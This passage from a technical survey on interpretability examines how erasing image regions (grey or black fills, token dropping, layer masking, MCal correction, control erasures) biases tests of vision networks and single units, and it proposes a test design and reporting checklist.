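The remaining position codes also show which positions are empty. A gap shaped like a pair of sunglasses therefore gives a different input from a square gap, and a network could in principle use the difference. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping makes a transformer completely insensitive to the fill's colour and the mask's shape. This is true of colour, because there is no fill, but may not hold for shape. A network that has seen only complete images has had no opportunity to learn to use the gap's shape, so mask leakage is a greater worry after retraining.

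### How much of the improvement comes from dropping?

The main transformer that Jain and colleagues tested, ViT-S, has 22 million parameters, and the ResNet-50 has 26 million. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were removed. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The results were similar for a smaller pair of networks, for irregular superpixels, and for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. In the tests with patches that didn't fit the grid, the transformer received slightly less of each image than the CNN and still did better.

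The LIME explanations for ViT-S were also the same for all eight fill colours, but this is true by construction and doesn't show that they were right. The top-k ablation test is more informative. The transformer's own explanation did best, followed by the explanation from a second ViT-S trained with a different random seed, while the ResNet's explanation had little effect. This would be expected if LIME picks up something specific to the transformer, but the ResNet's explanation may also have been poor because LIME used black patches to make it.

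These comparisons change both the network and the way of erasing. An additional experiment separates the two effects by blacking out patches for ViT-S too. With black patches, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet on class entropy, changed predictions and the similarity of the new classes. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the apparent advantage of token dropping in the main experiments comes from using a transformer.

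One likely reason is that the black patches lined up with the tokens. A transformer converts each patch into a token separately, so a visible patch next to a black one enters the first layer unchanged. In a CNN, first-layer filters that cross the border mix black pixels with visible ones. If this explanation is right, a black object-shaped mask should disrupt a transformer more than black squares on the grid, because it would leave some patches partly black.

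The fill can still bias a model whose architecture can accept a missing region, as the misdiagnosed brain scan from Sridhar and colleagues shows. Blocking attention to the erased patches, which has the same effect as dropping them, didn't always help much in their experiments either. On one of their three medical image datasets, the KL divergence between predictions on erased and clean images was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with blocked attention and 0.097 with the mean colour.

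That is a surprisingly weak result for token dropping, but it is hard to interpret because the divergence also rises when the model responds properly to lost evidence, which is not bias. A fill could lower the divergence by pushing the model towards predicting disease without good reason. The ResNet's crossword and maze predictions on ImageNet were much clearer errors, and dropping tokens did remove those.

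### Looking for spurious cues one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token dropping to find images that a model classifies correctly for the wrong reason, such as a watermark. They run the model on the complete image, then 196 more times with a different token missing each time. The influence of token k is

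Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the complete image and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability without token k. They then compare the tokens inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object. One score divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A score above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

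The two scores can disagree. Suppose the average influence is 0.002 inside the box and 0.0005 outside it. One token outside the box shows a watermark and has an influence of 0.03, while the strongest token inside has an influence of 0.01. The score for averages is 0.25, which looks harmless, but the score for maxima is 3.

Kang and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet and found that how a transformer was trained strongly affects how much it relies on such cues, even when the architecture is the same. In some classes, many images had high scores for several models, often because of watermarks or background artefacts.

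Removing one token out of 196 is about as mild as an erasure can be, so the change in output is a reasonable approximation of the effect of losing that token's information. The claim that the change reflects only the lost information, because the input stays within the model's natural input space, is too strong. Attention weights shift whenever a token is removed, and an ordinary transformer never trains on 195 tokens.

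Removing one token at a time can miss features that span several tokens. If a watermark covers six tokens and any five are enough to recognise it, dropping them one at a time has no effect, and the watermark's measured influence is zero. A snowy background is even more redundant. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the background, while a high score for a single small patch is stronger evidence that the model relies on it. The ratio of averages also becomes unstable if the influences inside the box are close to zero, or if some are negative and cancel the others.

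### Pruning tokens from a video

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares a fill with token removal on the same video networks. It introduces an attribution method for VideoMamba, which isn't a transformer. VideoMamba reads a video's tokens in sequence and keeps a running summary, called the state. Each new token adds to the state while older contributions fade.

Each map's score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. One version of the test fills the erased regions with the mean colour. The other, called pruning, feeds only the remaining tokens into the network.

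They also varied their method's settings, including β, which controls how strongly the method lowers a region's score when different parts of the network disagree about it. The table shows the effect of reducing β from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 clips from each of two datasets. The numbers are standardised differences, so values far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance, and positive values mean the lower β did better.

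| What the map ranks | Something-Something, mean colour | Something-Something, pruning | Kinetics-400, mean colour | Kinetics-400, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | +9.7 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.0 |
| Patches within each frame | +3.7 | −2.3 | +2.7 | −6.6 |
| All patches in the clip | +6.4 | −4.1 | +0.1 | −8.6 |

For whole frames, both versions of the test favour the lower setting. For patches, the mean colour favours the lower setting or shows no difference, while pruning favours the higher one, so a researcher who used only one version would choose a setting that depended on the version. Trędowicz and colleagues kept β at 2 throughout because no alternative was consistently better. The standardised differences don't show how large the effects are, and with 2,000 clips a small but consistent effect can produce a large standardised difference.

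Pruning needs no fill, but it changes how the network treats the remaining tokens. Suppose the state halves at every step and each token then adds 4. After three tokens, the first contributes 1, the second 2 and the third 4. Without the second token, the first is halved only once and contributes 2. VideoMamba also has a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, and pruning puts tokens from different places next to each other.

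### Masking every layer of a CNN

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed *layer masking* to give CNNs something like token dropping. It runs the original network with its weights unchanged and tracks the erased area from layer to layer.

Before each convolution, the method clears the erased positions and then fills a narrow band along the inside of the hole. It gives each erased position next to the border the average of its known neighbours, and repeats this until the band is as wide as the filter. Take a single row of numbers with five erased positions in the middle and a filter that covers three positions at a time:

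| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 6 | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | 3 | 5 |
| Padded | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A simple edge detector might subtract each position's left neighbour from its right neighbour. At the position with the value 3, it gives 5 − 0 = 5 if zeros fill the hole, but 5 − 3 = 2 with the padding. One step to the left, inside the hole, it gives 3 with zeros and 0 with the padding. The padding therefore avoids the bright false edge that zeros produced around the square in the dog photograph.

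After the convolution, the method updates the mask so that an output stays erased only if every input under the filter was erased. The hole in the example therefore shrinks from five positions to three. If Balasubramanian and Feizi had instead discarded every output that touched the hole, the visible area would shrink at each layer and might soon vanish. Where the network adds the results of two paths, a position counts as erased if either path marks it as erased. Near the end, the network normally averages each feature map over all positions, but the method averages over only those that aren't erased.

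Layer masking therefore still uses a fill, but a narrow one that it recomputes at each layer from the surrounding values. Most of the improvement seems to depend on this fill. The table gives the area under the curve of ResNet-50's accuracy as pieces of the image are erased, averaged over three ways of dividing the image and three orders of erasing the pieces.

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.388 |
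| Grey fill | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros as padding | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Layer masking in all layers | 0.560 |

With zeros as padding, tracking the mask through the whole network is hardly better than painting the region grey.

The full method works best for scattered square patches. With half the patches removed, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.577 when patches were removed in random order and 0.484 when the most salient were removed first. Removing important patches therefore lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, as it should, whereas the reverse was true with black or grey fill.

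Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. When Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 square patches that LIME ranked highest, accuracy fell to 0.334 if LIME had used layer masking, 0.609 if it had used grey and 0.701 if it had used black. This is fairly strong evidence, because a test with grey patches should, if anything, favour the explanation made with grey.

Training changes which method is best. This table gives the area under the accuracy curve for square patches erased in random order.

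| Network | Grey patches in training? | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | No | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| AlexNet | No | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 0.661 | 0.561 |
| MobileNet-v3 | Yes | 0.621 | 0.605 |

A network trained on images with grey patches handles them better than layer masking, which was not part of its training, so it helps to know how a network was trained before using layer masking on it. A network can also get the right answer from the outline of the erased region, so high accuracy after erasure doesn't guarantee low bias.

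### What the outline gives away

To measure how much the mask's shape reveals about an object's class, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered each object exactly, using human-drawn outlines. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner, and used the broken mask on the same photograph. The broken mask covers as many pixels but no longer has the object's shape, and it usually leaves part of the object visible. Accuracy should therefore be much higher with the broken mask, unless the intact mask's shape reveals the class.

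The network could even recognise some classes, such as T-shirts, more reliably when an intact mask in the shape of the object covered it completely than when a broken mask might have left part of it visible. On average over all classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as a sign that layer masking reveals the least about the shape.

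The comparison assumes that the fill disturbs the network equally whether the object is hidden or partly visible, which may not be true. When the object is hidden, accuracy is already low, so a disruptive fill can't reduce it as much as when part of the object is visible. Layer masking's larger gap could therefore come partly from disrupting the network less, whatever it does to the shape. The results for the intact mask are easier to interpret, because all three methods leave the same pixels visible. If a network is right more often with a black or grey fill than with layer masking, the extra correct answers probably come from the filled patch.

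Training on grey patches didn't solve this problem. The ResNet-50 still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths. It had learned to keep working when a grey patch covered part of a picture, but the training hadn't discouraged it from using the patch's shape as a clue. For pizzas and crates, whose masks cover most of the picture and have uninformative outlines, grey worked better than layer masking.

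### Training on incomplete images

An experimenter who controls a model's training can routinely include images with missing regions. Jain and colleagues trained new versions of both networks on images with a random half of the patches missing, blacking out the patches for the ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. The new ResNet changed its predictions less often, and with it, the top-k ablation test could separate the rankings.

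The ViT-S trained with dropped tokens behaved almost exactly like the original. This is some of the best evidence for token dropping, because if shorter sets of tokens had disrupted the original model's predictions, training on such sets should have made a visible difference. However, the comparison measured how often predictions changed, and two networks can be equally stable while relying on different parts of an image.

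Training each of the larger networks takes about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and the result depends on the masks used in training. Training on random grid squares doesn't prepare a network for one large hole shaped like a dog. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that retraining may be impractical if masks in later tests vary greatly in shape.

The more serious drawback, as with ROAR, is that the experimenter is no longer testing the original model. The training may also change what the model relies on, because a network that often receives only half of the picture does better if it learns several cues for the same class. A network that recognised huskies only by the snow could learn to use the sleds as well, and erasing the snow would then have little effect.

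Hase and colleagues avoid this mismatch by including such training when they first build the model. People then use and explain the same text classifier, which has learned from both complete and shortened texts, so any conclusions are about that model. But this doesn't help someone who wants to study an existing network, or a unit that another researcher has already found in one.

### Correcting the answers of a frozen model

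Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and adjust only its final scores. Their method, MCal, takes the logits f(x') that the network gives for a filled image x' and transforms them into

W f(x') + b

where W is a matrix and b is a vector. With four classes, W has 16 numbers and b has 4. The method chooses them to minimise

L(W, b) = E[ −ln p(c | W f(x') + b) ]

where c is the class that the network predicted for the clean image, p is the probability of that class according to the corrected logits, and E is the average over many pairs of clean and filled images. If the corrected logits give the clean prediction a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and at 0.8 it is only 0.22.

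This should work if, for example, black patches add 3 to the logit for "healthy" in every brain scan and change nothing else, because subtracting 3 from that logit then removes the bias completely. The fitting is also quick, taking at most five seconds per run in one set of experiments. The objective is *convex*, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Many choices of W and b are equally good, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, although Sridhar and colleagues say the search always reaches the same solution.

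The bias tends to grow as more of the image is erased, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of erasure. They tested MCal on medical scans, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. On the image dataset where black patches had produced a divergence of 0.170, MCal reduced it to 0.009. On one of the three tabular datasets, MCal reduced the divergence from 0.102 to 0.00002, while retraining reduced it to about 0.006. Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a divergence of 0.0007.

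The comparison with retraining isn't quite even, because MCal had a separate correction for each level of erasure, while one retrained network had to handle them all. That network also trained on images with each patch missing half the time, independently of the others. If a scan has 16 patches, as the tested levels suggest, only about 1% of the training images would have lost 13 or more, yet the tests went up to 15. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single correction for all levels, it usually did worse than retraining. In longer runs on the tabular data, either approach could do better.

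They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact in the model's outputs. This may be true of a constant shift towards "healthy", but a low divergence doesn't prove it, because the method learns to reproduce the clean image's answer even for filled images that no longer contain the evidence for it.

Suppose 60 out of 100 scans show a tumour, each tumour fits inside one patch, and the model classifies every complete scan correctly and has no missingness bias. It predicts "tumour" with certainty when a tumour is visible and "healthy" with certainty otherwise. If each patch has an 80% chance of being erased, the tumour stays visible in 12 scans on average, and the model predicts "healthy" for the other 88, 48 of which had a tumour.

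| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tumor" if the tumour is visible | 1 | close to 1 |
| Probability of "tumor" if none is visible | 0 | 0.55 |
| Scans with the answer "tumor" | 12 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 52 | 60 |

MCal can't distinguish a hidden tumour from a healthy brain because the model gives both the same logits. It can only learn that 48 of the 88 scans (55%) had a tumour, so it changes the answer to "tumor" for all 88. Accuracy rises from 52% to 60%.

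Before the correction, hiding a tumour lowered the probability of "tumor" from 1 to 0, and the whole drop was due to lost evidence. After the correction, the drop is only about 0.45 and the predicted class doesn't change, so an experimenter could conclude that the tumour matters much less than it does. The corrected probability is a good estimate of the model's output on the complete scan. But an erasure test is meant to measure the model's output without the evidence, and the correction removes part of that effect.

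This also makes some of the evidence for MCal less convincing. Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model scored better after the correction on *sufficiency*, which measures how much confidence the model loses when only the top-ranked features remain. But MCal trains the model to keep its clean prediction when features are missing, so it could improve this score for any ranking. Scoring a random ranking before and after the correction would show how much of the gain comes from better explanations.

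They also report that confidence fell less when the top-ranked features were removed. They count this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the correction was compensating for lost evidence. A better check would use scans where experts have marked the tumour, and compare the correction's effect when the tumour is visible with its effect when the tumour is hidden. A correction that removes only missingness bias should restore the model's original answer when the tumour is visible and leave the answer unchanged when it is hidden.

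MCal doesn't help an experimenter who studies units, because it acts after the last layer and leaves every activation inside the network unchanged. If a black patch excites or suppresses a unit, it still does so with MCal, and the activation drop stays the same.

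## Erasing a concept to test a single unit

Suppose a researcher looks at the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, sees a dog in nearly all of them, and concludes that the unit detects dogs. To test this, they can erase the dog from a photograph and check whether the activation falls.

### Covering one place at a time

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and tracked the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the intact picture. In a picture of an Afghan hound, that map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. They concluded that their visualisations show the image structure that stimulates a map.

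Zeiler and Fergus's main control was to put the same square in other places. They also compared masks over dogs' eyes and noses with masks over random parts of the dogs. The difference described earlier for layer 5 almost disappeared in layer 7, where the disagreement between photographs was 0.068 or 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts, with margins of error above 0.01. They suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

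In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used much smaller patches of random pixels to measure each unit's *receptive field*, the area of the image that affects its activation. They compared two CNNs with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene.

For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of 200,000. They moved an 11 by 11 patch across each image in steps of 3 pixels, which gave about 5,000 altered copies, and recorded how much the activation changed at each position. They then centred these *discrepancy maps* on the place where the unit had responded most and averaged them. For the scene network, the measured fields were much smaller than the architecture allows:

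| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

Zhou and colleagues used these fields to cut out the parts of images that each unit responded to and asked online workers what the 60 strongest examples had in common. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although it was trained without object labels.

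Using the same patch at thousands of positions gives some protection against missingness bias, because an effect that is equal everywhere can't create a peak in the map. But random pixels contrast more with a clear sky than with gravel, so the effect may vary by position. People named the objects by looking at the cut-outs, not by erasing whole objects. A single patch covers only about 2% of a field 72 pixels wide, which is enough to locate what the unit responds to but leaves most of a dog visible.

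A discrepancy map also may not show whether the activation rose or fell. The algorithm in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) adds up absolute changes, so a patch that raises the activation by 3 gets the same score as one that lowers it by 3. This is reasonable for measuring a receptive field, but a test of a dog detector should keep the sign, because a rise could mean that the unit responds to the patch itself.

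### Editing the picture instead

Newer studies often use a generative model to change the concept instead of a fixed fill. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model that designs its own experiments on a unit. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, MAIA uses GPT-4V, generates images with Stable Diffusion and edits them from written instructions with Instruct-Pix2Pix. To test a supposed dog detector, MAIA could replace the dog with a cat and measure the unit's activation again.

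Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on real units and on synthetic ones with known correct descriptions, and found its descriptions comparable to human experts'. The synthetic units are a valuable control, but they test the final description, not each edit. Instruct-Pix2Pix works without a mask, so removing the dog may also change its lead, the lighting or the grass. Even then, MAIA could reach the right description from its other experiments.

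*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a successor called SAIA, which checks its own conclusions. In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognises teddy bears better in educational settings. It then generated images of teddy bears with and without such a setting and compared the model's scores. The scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its explanation. It usually stops after two to four such rounds.

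Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with deliberately added dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score falls when the bird isn't on a beach. SAIA's explanations improved as it checked and revised them. Generating complete pictures avoids holes and their edges, but the pictures with and without the attribute differ in many other ways, so the comparison depends on averages over varied images. They also measured the scores of whole models, not single units.

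*AnyBottle* (2026) applies a MAIA-style agent to single learned features. Its prompt recommends testing one to three new pictures or edits per experiment, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds. With so few edits per experiment, the agent could easily mistake a side effect of the editor for an effect of the concept, unless it also makes a control edit.

*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to name units, comes closest to erasing a concept to test a single unit. An image-to-image model removes the object named in a unit's label and is meant to preserve the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano and a steam train lowered the activations of two ResNet-50 units to near zero, and altering or removing a barometer lowered a third unit's activation. *LINE* presents these results as confirmation that its labels capture what causes the activations, but acknowledges limitations of the procedure.

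A fall to near zero is a large effect, but removing a steam train probably also removes its smoke and perhaps its tracks. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photographs would show how much the editing itself affects the unit.

### How large is the bias for a unit?

The size of missingness bias for a typical unit is unknown. Jain and colleagues measured the bias on predicted classes and LIME explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the edge of a mask raised activations in early layers for one dog photograph, but their measurements across many images also use the network's classifications.

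We can't estimate the effect of grey fill on a single unit from the class results, because a class score combines many units, and grey may excite some and suppress others. A unit could respond normally to a half-erased picture that the network classifies as a maze, or respond strongly to grey in a network whose predictions hardly change.

Some units respond to features that a fill adds. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and one third-layer map responded to mesh patterns. Filling a region with a grey square adds four corners to the image, and a grid of erased patches looks like a mesh.

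Many units' outputs also pass through a *rectifier*, which sets negative values to zero and so hides any fall below zero. Suppose a unit's value before the rectifier is 2, erasing the dog lowers it by 5, and the grey fill lowers it by 3.

| Image | Before the rectifier | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 |
| Dog erased | −6 | 0 |
| Background erased | −1 | 0 |

After the rectifier, both erasures give a drop of 2, so the dog seems no more important than the background. The values before the rectifier differ by 5, which is the dog's true effect.

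An early unit's receptive field covers only part of the erased region. If a square hole is 100 pixels wide and the receptive field is 19 pixels wide, about 48% of the windows that touch the hole contain only fill, and the rest cross its border. None of these windows contained a whole dog even before the erasure, so the summed drop for such a unit mostly reflects the change from fur to grey and the new edges.

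For deeper units, the border's position within the receptive field also matters. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the influence of pixels across the field approaches a bell-shaped distribution, so a border through the center should affect a unit much more than one near the edge.

### Subtracting a control erasure

A *control erasure* estimates the effect of erasure itself by covering a matched region that does not contain the concept. In an invented example, a unit thought to detect dogs has an activation of 8.0 for the original photograph. The researcher erases the dog in one copy of the photograph and a background patch of the same shape and size in another.

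| Fill | Dog erased | Control erased | Drop for dog | Drop for control | Drop beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 6.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The raw drop in activation is two and a half times as large with grey as with blur, but grey lowers the activation by 3.5 even when the dog is still in view. After subtracting each fill's control drop, the drop due to the dog is 1.5 with both fills.

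Write x′ for the image without the dog and x″ for the image without the control region. The calculation is then

[a(x) − a(x′)] − [a(x) − a(x″)] = a(x″) − a(x′)

The original activation cancels out, leaving a comparison between two pictures that both contain a hole. The control can therefore remove an effect that the two holes share.

The agreement between grey and blur is encouraging but not conclusive, because blur may leave some of the dog visible. If blur leaves a third of the evidence and the effect is proportional to the evidence removed, the estimated full effect of losing the dog would be 2.25 with blur and 1.5 with grey, and the match would be a coincidence.

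### When the subtraction fails

The content of the control region may also affect the unit's response. Suppose the unit also responds to grass, and the control erasure removes grass that contributes 1.0 to its response. The control drop with grey fill would then be 4.5 instead of 3.5, and the drop beyond control would fall to 0.5. If the region instead held something that suppresses the unit, erasing it would make the control drop too small and the drop beyond control too large.

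Such a region can be hard to recognise by eye. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer map whose strongest image patches seemed to have little in common, until a visualisation showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects. Using several control regions helps show how much the choice of region can shift the result. If three of them give 4.1, 4.4 and 5.0, their average is 4.5, but they differ by as much as 0.9.

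The subtraction also assumes that the effects of the fill and the dog add up. Suppose the true effect of losing the dog is 3.0, but grey halves whatever activation remains and blur reduces it by a tenth:

| Fill | Dog erased | Control erased | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Blur | 4.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 0.625 |

Both differences are too small, but the ratios are correct, because the activation without the dog would be 5.0 out of 8.0, or 0.625. In the first example, the differences agreed but the ratios were 0.67 and 0.80. Calculating both differences and ratios can therefore suggest how the fill acts, although two fills are too few to be sure and a real network may fit neither pattern.

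Finally, masks of equal area can have borders of very different lengths. A dog-shaped mask might have a border of 400 pixels, while a 60 by 60 square of the same area has only 240. If a grey fill lowers the activation by 1.0 for every 100 pixels of border, the dog mask lowers it by 4.0 and the square by 2.4. The drop beyond control would be 1.6 even if the unit did not respond to dogs at all. Using the same dog-shaped mask elsewhere in the picture as the control avoids this, as long as the new position is equally close to the centre of the unit's receptive field and contrasts about as much with the fill.

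### A test for one unit

The following design combines these precautions with checks from several of the studies:

1. Choose photographs that played no part in finding the unit, and include dogs that activate it only moderately. If the researcher picks the photographs with the highest activations, almost any change is more likely to lower the activation than to raise it.
2. Decide where to read the unit, and use the value before the rectifier if possible. Record both the activation at the original position and the maximum over the whole map, because a second dog can keep the maximum high after the first has gone.
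3. Erase the dog with several fills that have different weaknesses, such as mean grey, blur and inpainting. In a vision transformer, token dropping can be another. An error that comes from one fill is less likely to appear with all of them.
4. Repeat every erasure on several control regions, with the same mask and fill. This estimates the effect of having a hole in the picture.
5. Check that the dog has gone, using people or a separate detection model. An inpainter may paint another dog, and a blurred dog may still be recognisable. If the dog is still there, a small drop says little about the unit.
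6. Insert the dog into photographs without one, and insert other objects of the same size as controls. Erasure can miss a concept when other evidence keeps the unit active, while insertion tests whether the concept can activate the unit in a new setting.
7. Run the same procedure on units with known behaviour. A unit that responds to dogs should show a drop beyond control, and one that doesn't should show almost none. Otherwise the problem may lie in the test.
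8. Give the results separately for each fill. Results of 4.0 and −1.0 have the same average as 1.5 and 1.5, but they point to a serious disagreement.

Before erasing anything, the researcher can check whether the unit responds differently to natural photographs with and without dogs. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to validate descriptions of units. It requires a p-value below 0.05 on a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares ranks, and an effect size of at least 0.330.

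This needs no fill, but it can't separate the effect of dogs from that of whatever tends to appear with them. The paper also allows groups as small as three images. With three in each group, no unit could pass an exact test. The strongest possible result, in which the three concept images have the three highest activations, would occur by chance one time in 20, giving a p-value of exactly 0.05.

For the insertion step, suppose an empty street gives an activation of 0.5, pasting in a dog raises it to 6.0, and pasting in a fire hydrant as a control raises it to 2.0. The increases are 5.5 and 1.5, so the dog raises the activation by 4.0 more than the control does. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a looser test, which measures how consistently a unit responds to images generated from a proposed description. Generated images of dogs may also contain lawns and leads, so pasting the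 same dog into several scenes gives a more specific result.

Insertion is especially useful for units that respond to the absence of a feature, because an erasure test on ordinary examples could overlook them. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives a toy example in which the missing feature is a green pixel. The original image had no such pixel to erase, and its attribution map showed no strong sign of suppression. Inserting the pixel produced a much stronger inhibitory signal in the map.

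Units with known behaviour are harder to obtain. One source is the synthetic units used for MAIA. Li and colleagues also show how to build models with known dependencies by combining an object detector with an attribute detector. But those detectors may respond to grey and blur differently from a unit in an ordinary network.

A vision researcher could also adapt a test for text that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes. Bastings and colleagues add a known shortcut word to the data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method finds it. The vision researcher could add a small symbol to every photograph of one class, then look for a unit that responds to it. Because they have the photographs without the symbol, they can measure the symbol's effect without any fill and check each fill's result against that measurement. A fill that works for a small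 symbol might not work for a whole dog, but failure on the symbol would be a clear reason to doubt the fill.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They wrote it for attribution maps and explicitly left mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, out of scope. They also describe it as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Most of the items carry over to a unit test with small changes:

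| Checklist item | What to report for a unit |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Network, training recipe, layer, unit and whether the value comes before or after the rectifier |
| R2. Features and display | Source and size of the masks, and whether the results keep their sign |
| R3. Reference | Exact fill, including pixel values or blur settings |
| R4. Meaning of absence | One fixed fill or an average over samples from a named generator |
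| R5. Sampling | Number of photographs and controls, and how the researcher chose them |
| R6. Mathematical guarantees | That the drops for different regions need not add up to the original activation |
| R7. Approximation and randomness | Random seeds, samples per image and spread of the results |
| R8. Sanity check | Result after replacing the network's weights with random ones |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Insertion results, and the drop after shifting the mask slightly |
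| R10. Known failure modes | Remaining evidence, differences in mask shape and values stuck at zero |

The random-weight check in R8 takes little compute and helps here. A unit in an untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, so if erasing dogs consistently produced a larger drop than erasing control regions, that would suggest the two kinds of region differ in something simpler, such as brightness or contrast.

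Sarpong and Commey consider a result's dependence on the reference a failure only if the researcher leaves the reference out or presents the result as the only correct one. In the invented example, a researcher could report that the activation fell by 5.0 with grey and by 2.0 with blur, alongside the control drops of 3.5 and 0.5. Reporting only that "removing the dog lowered the activation by 5.0" would omit the grey fill and attribute its effect to the dog.
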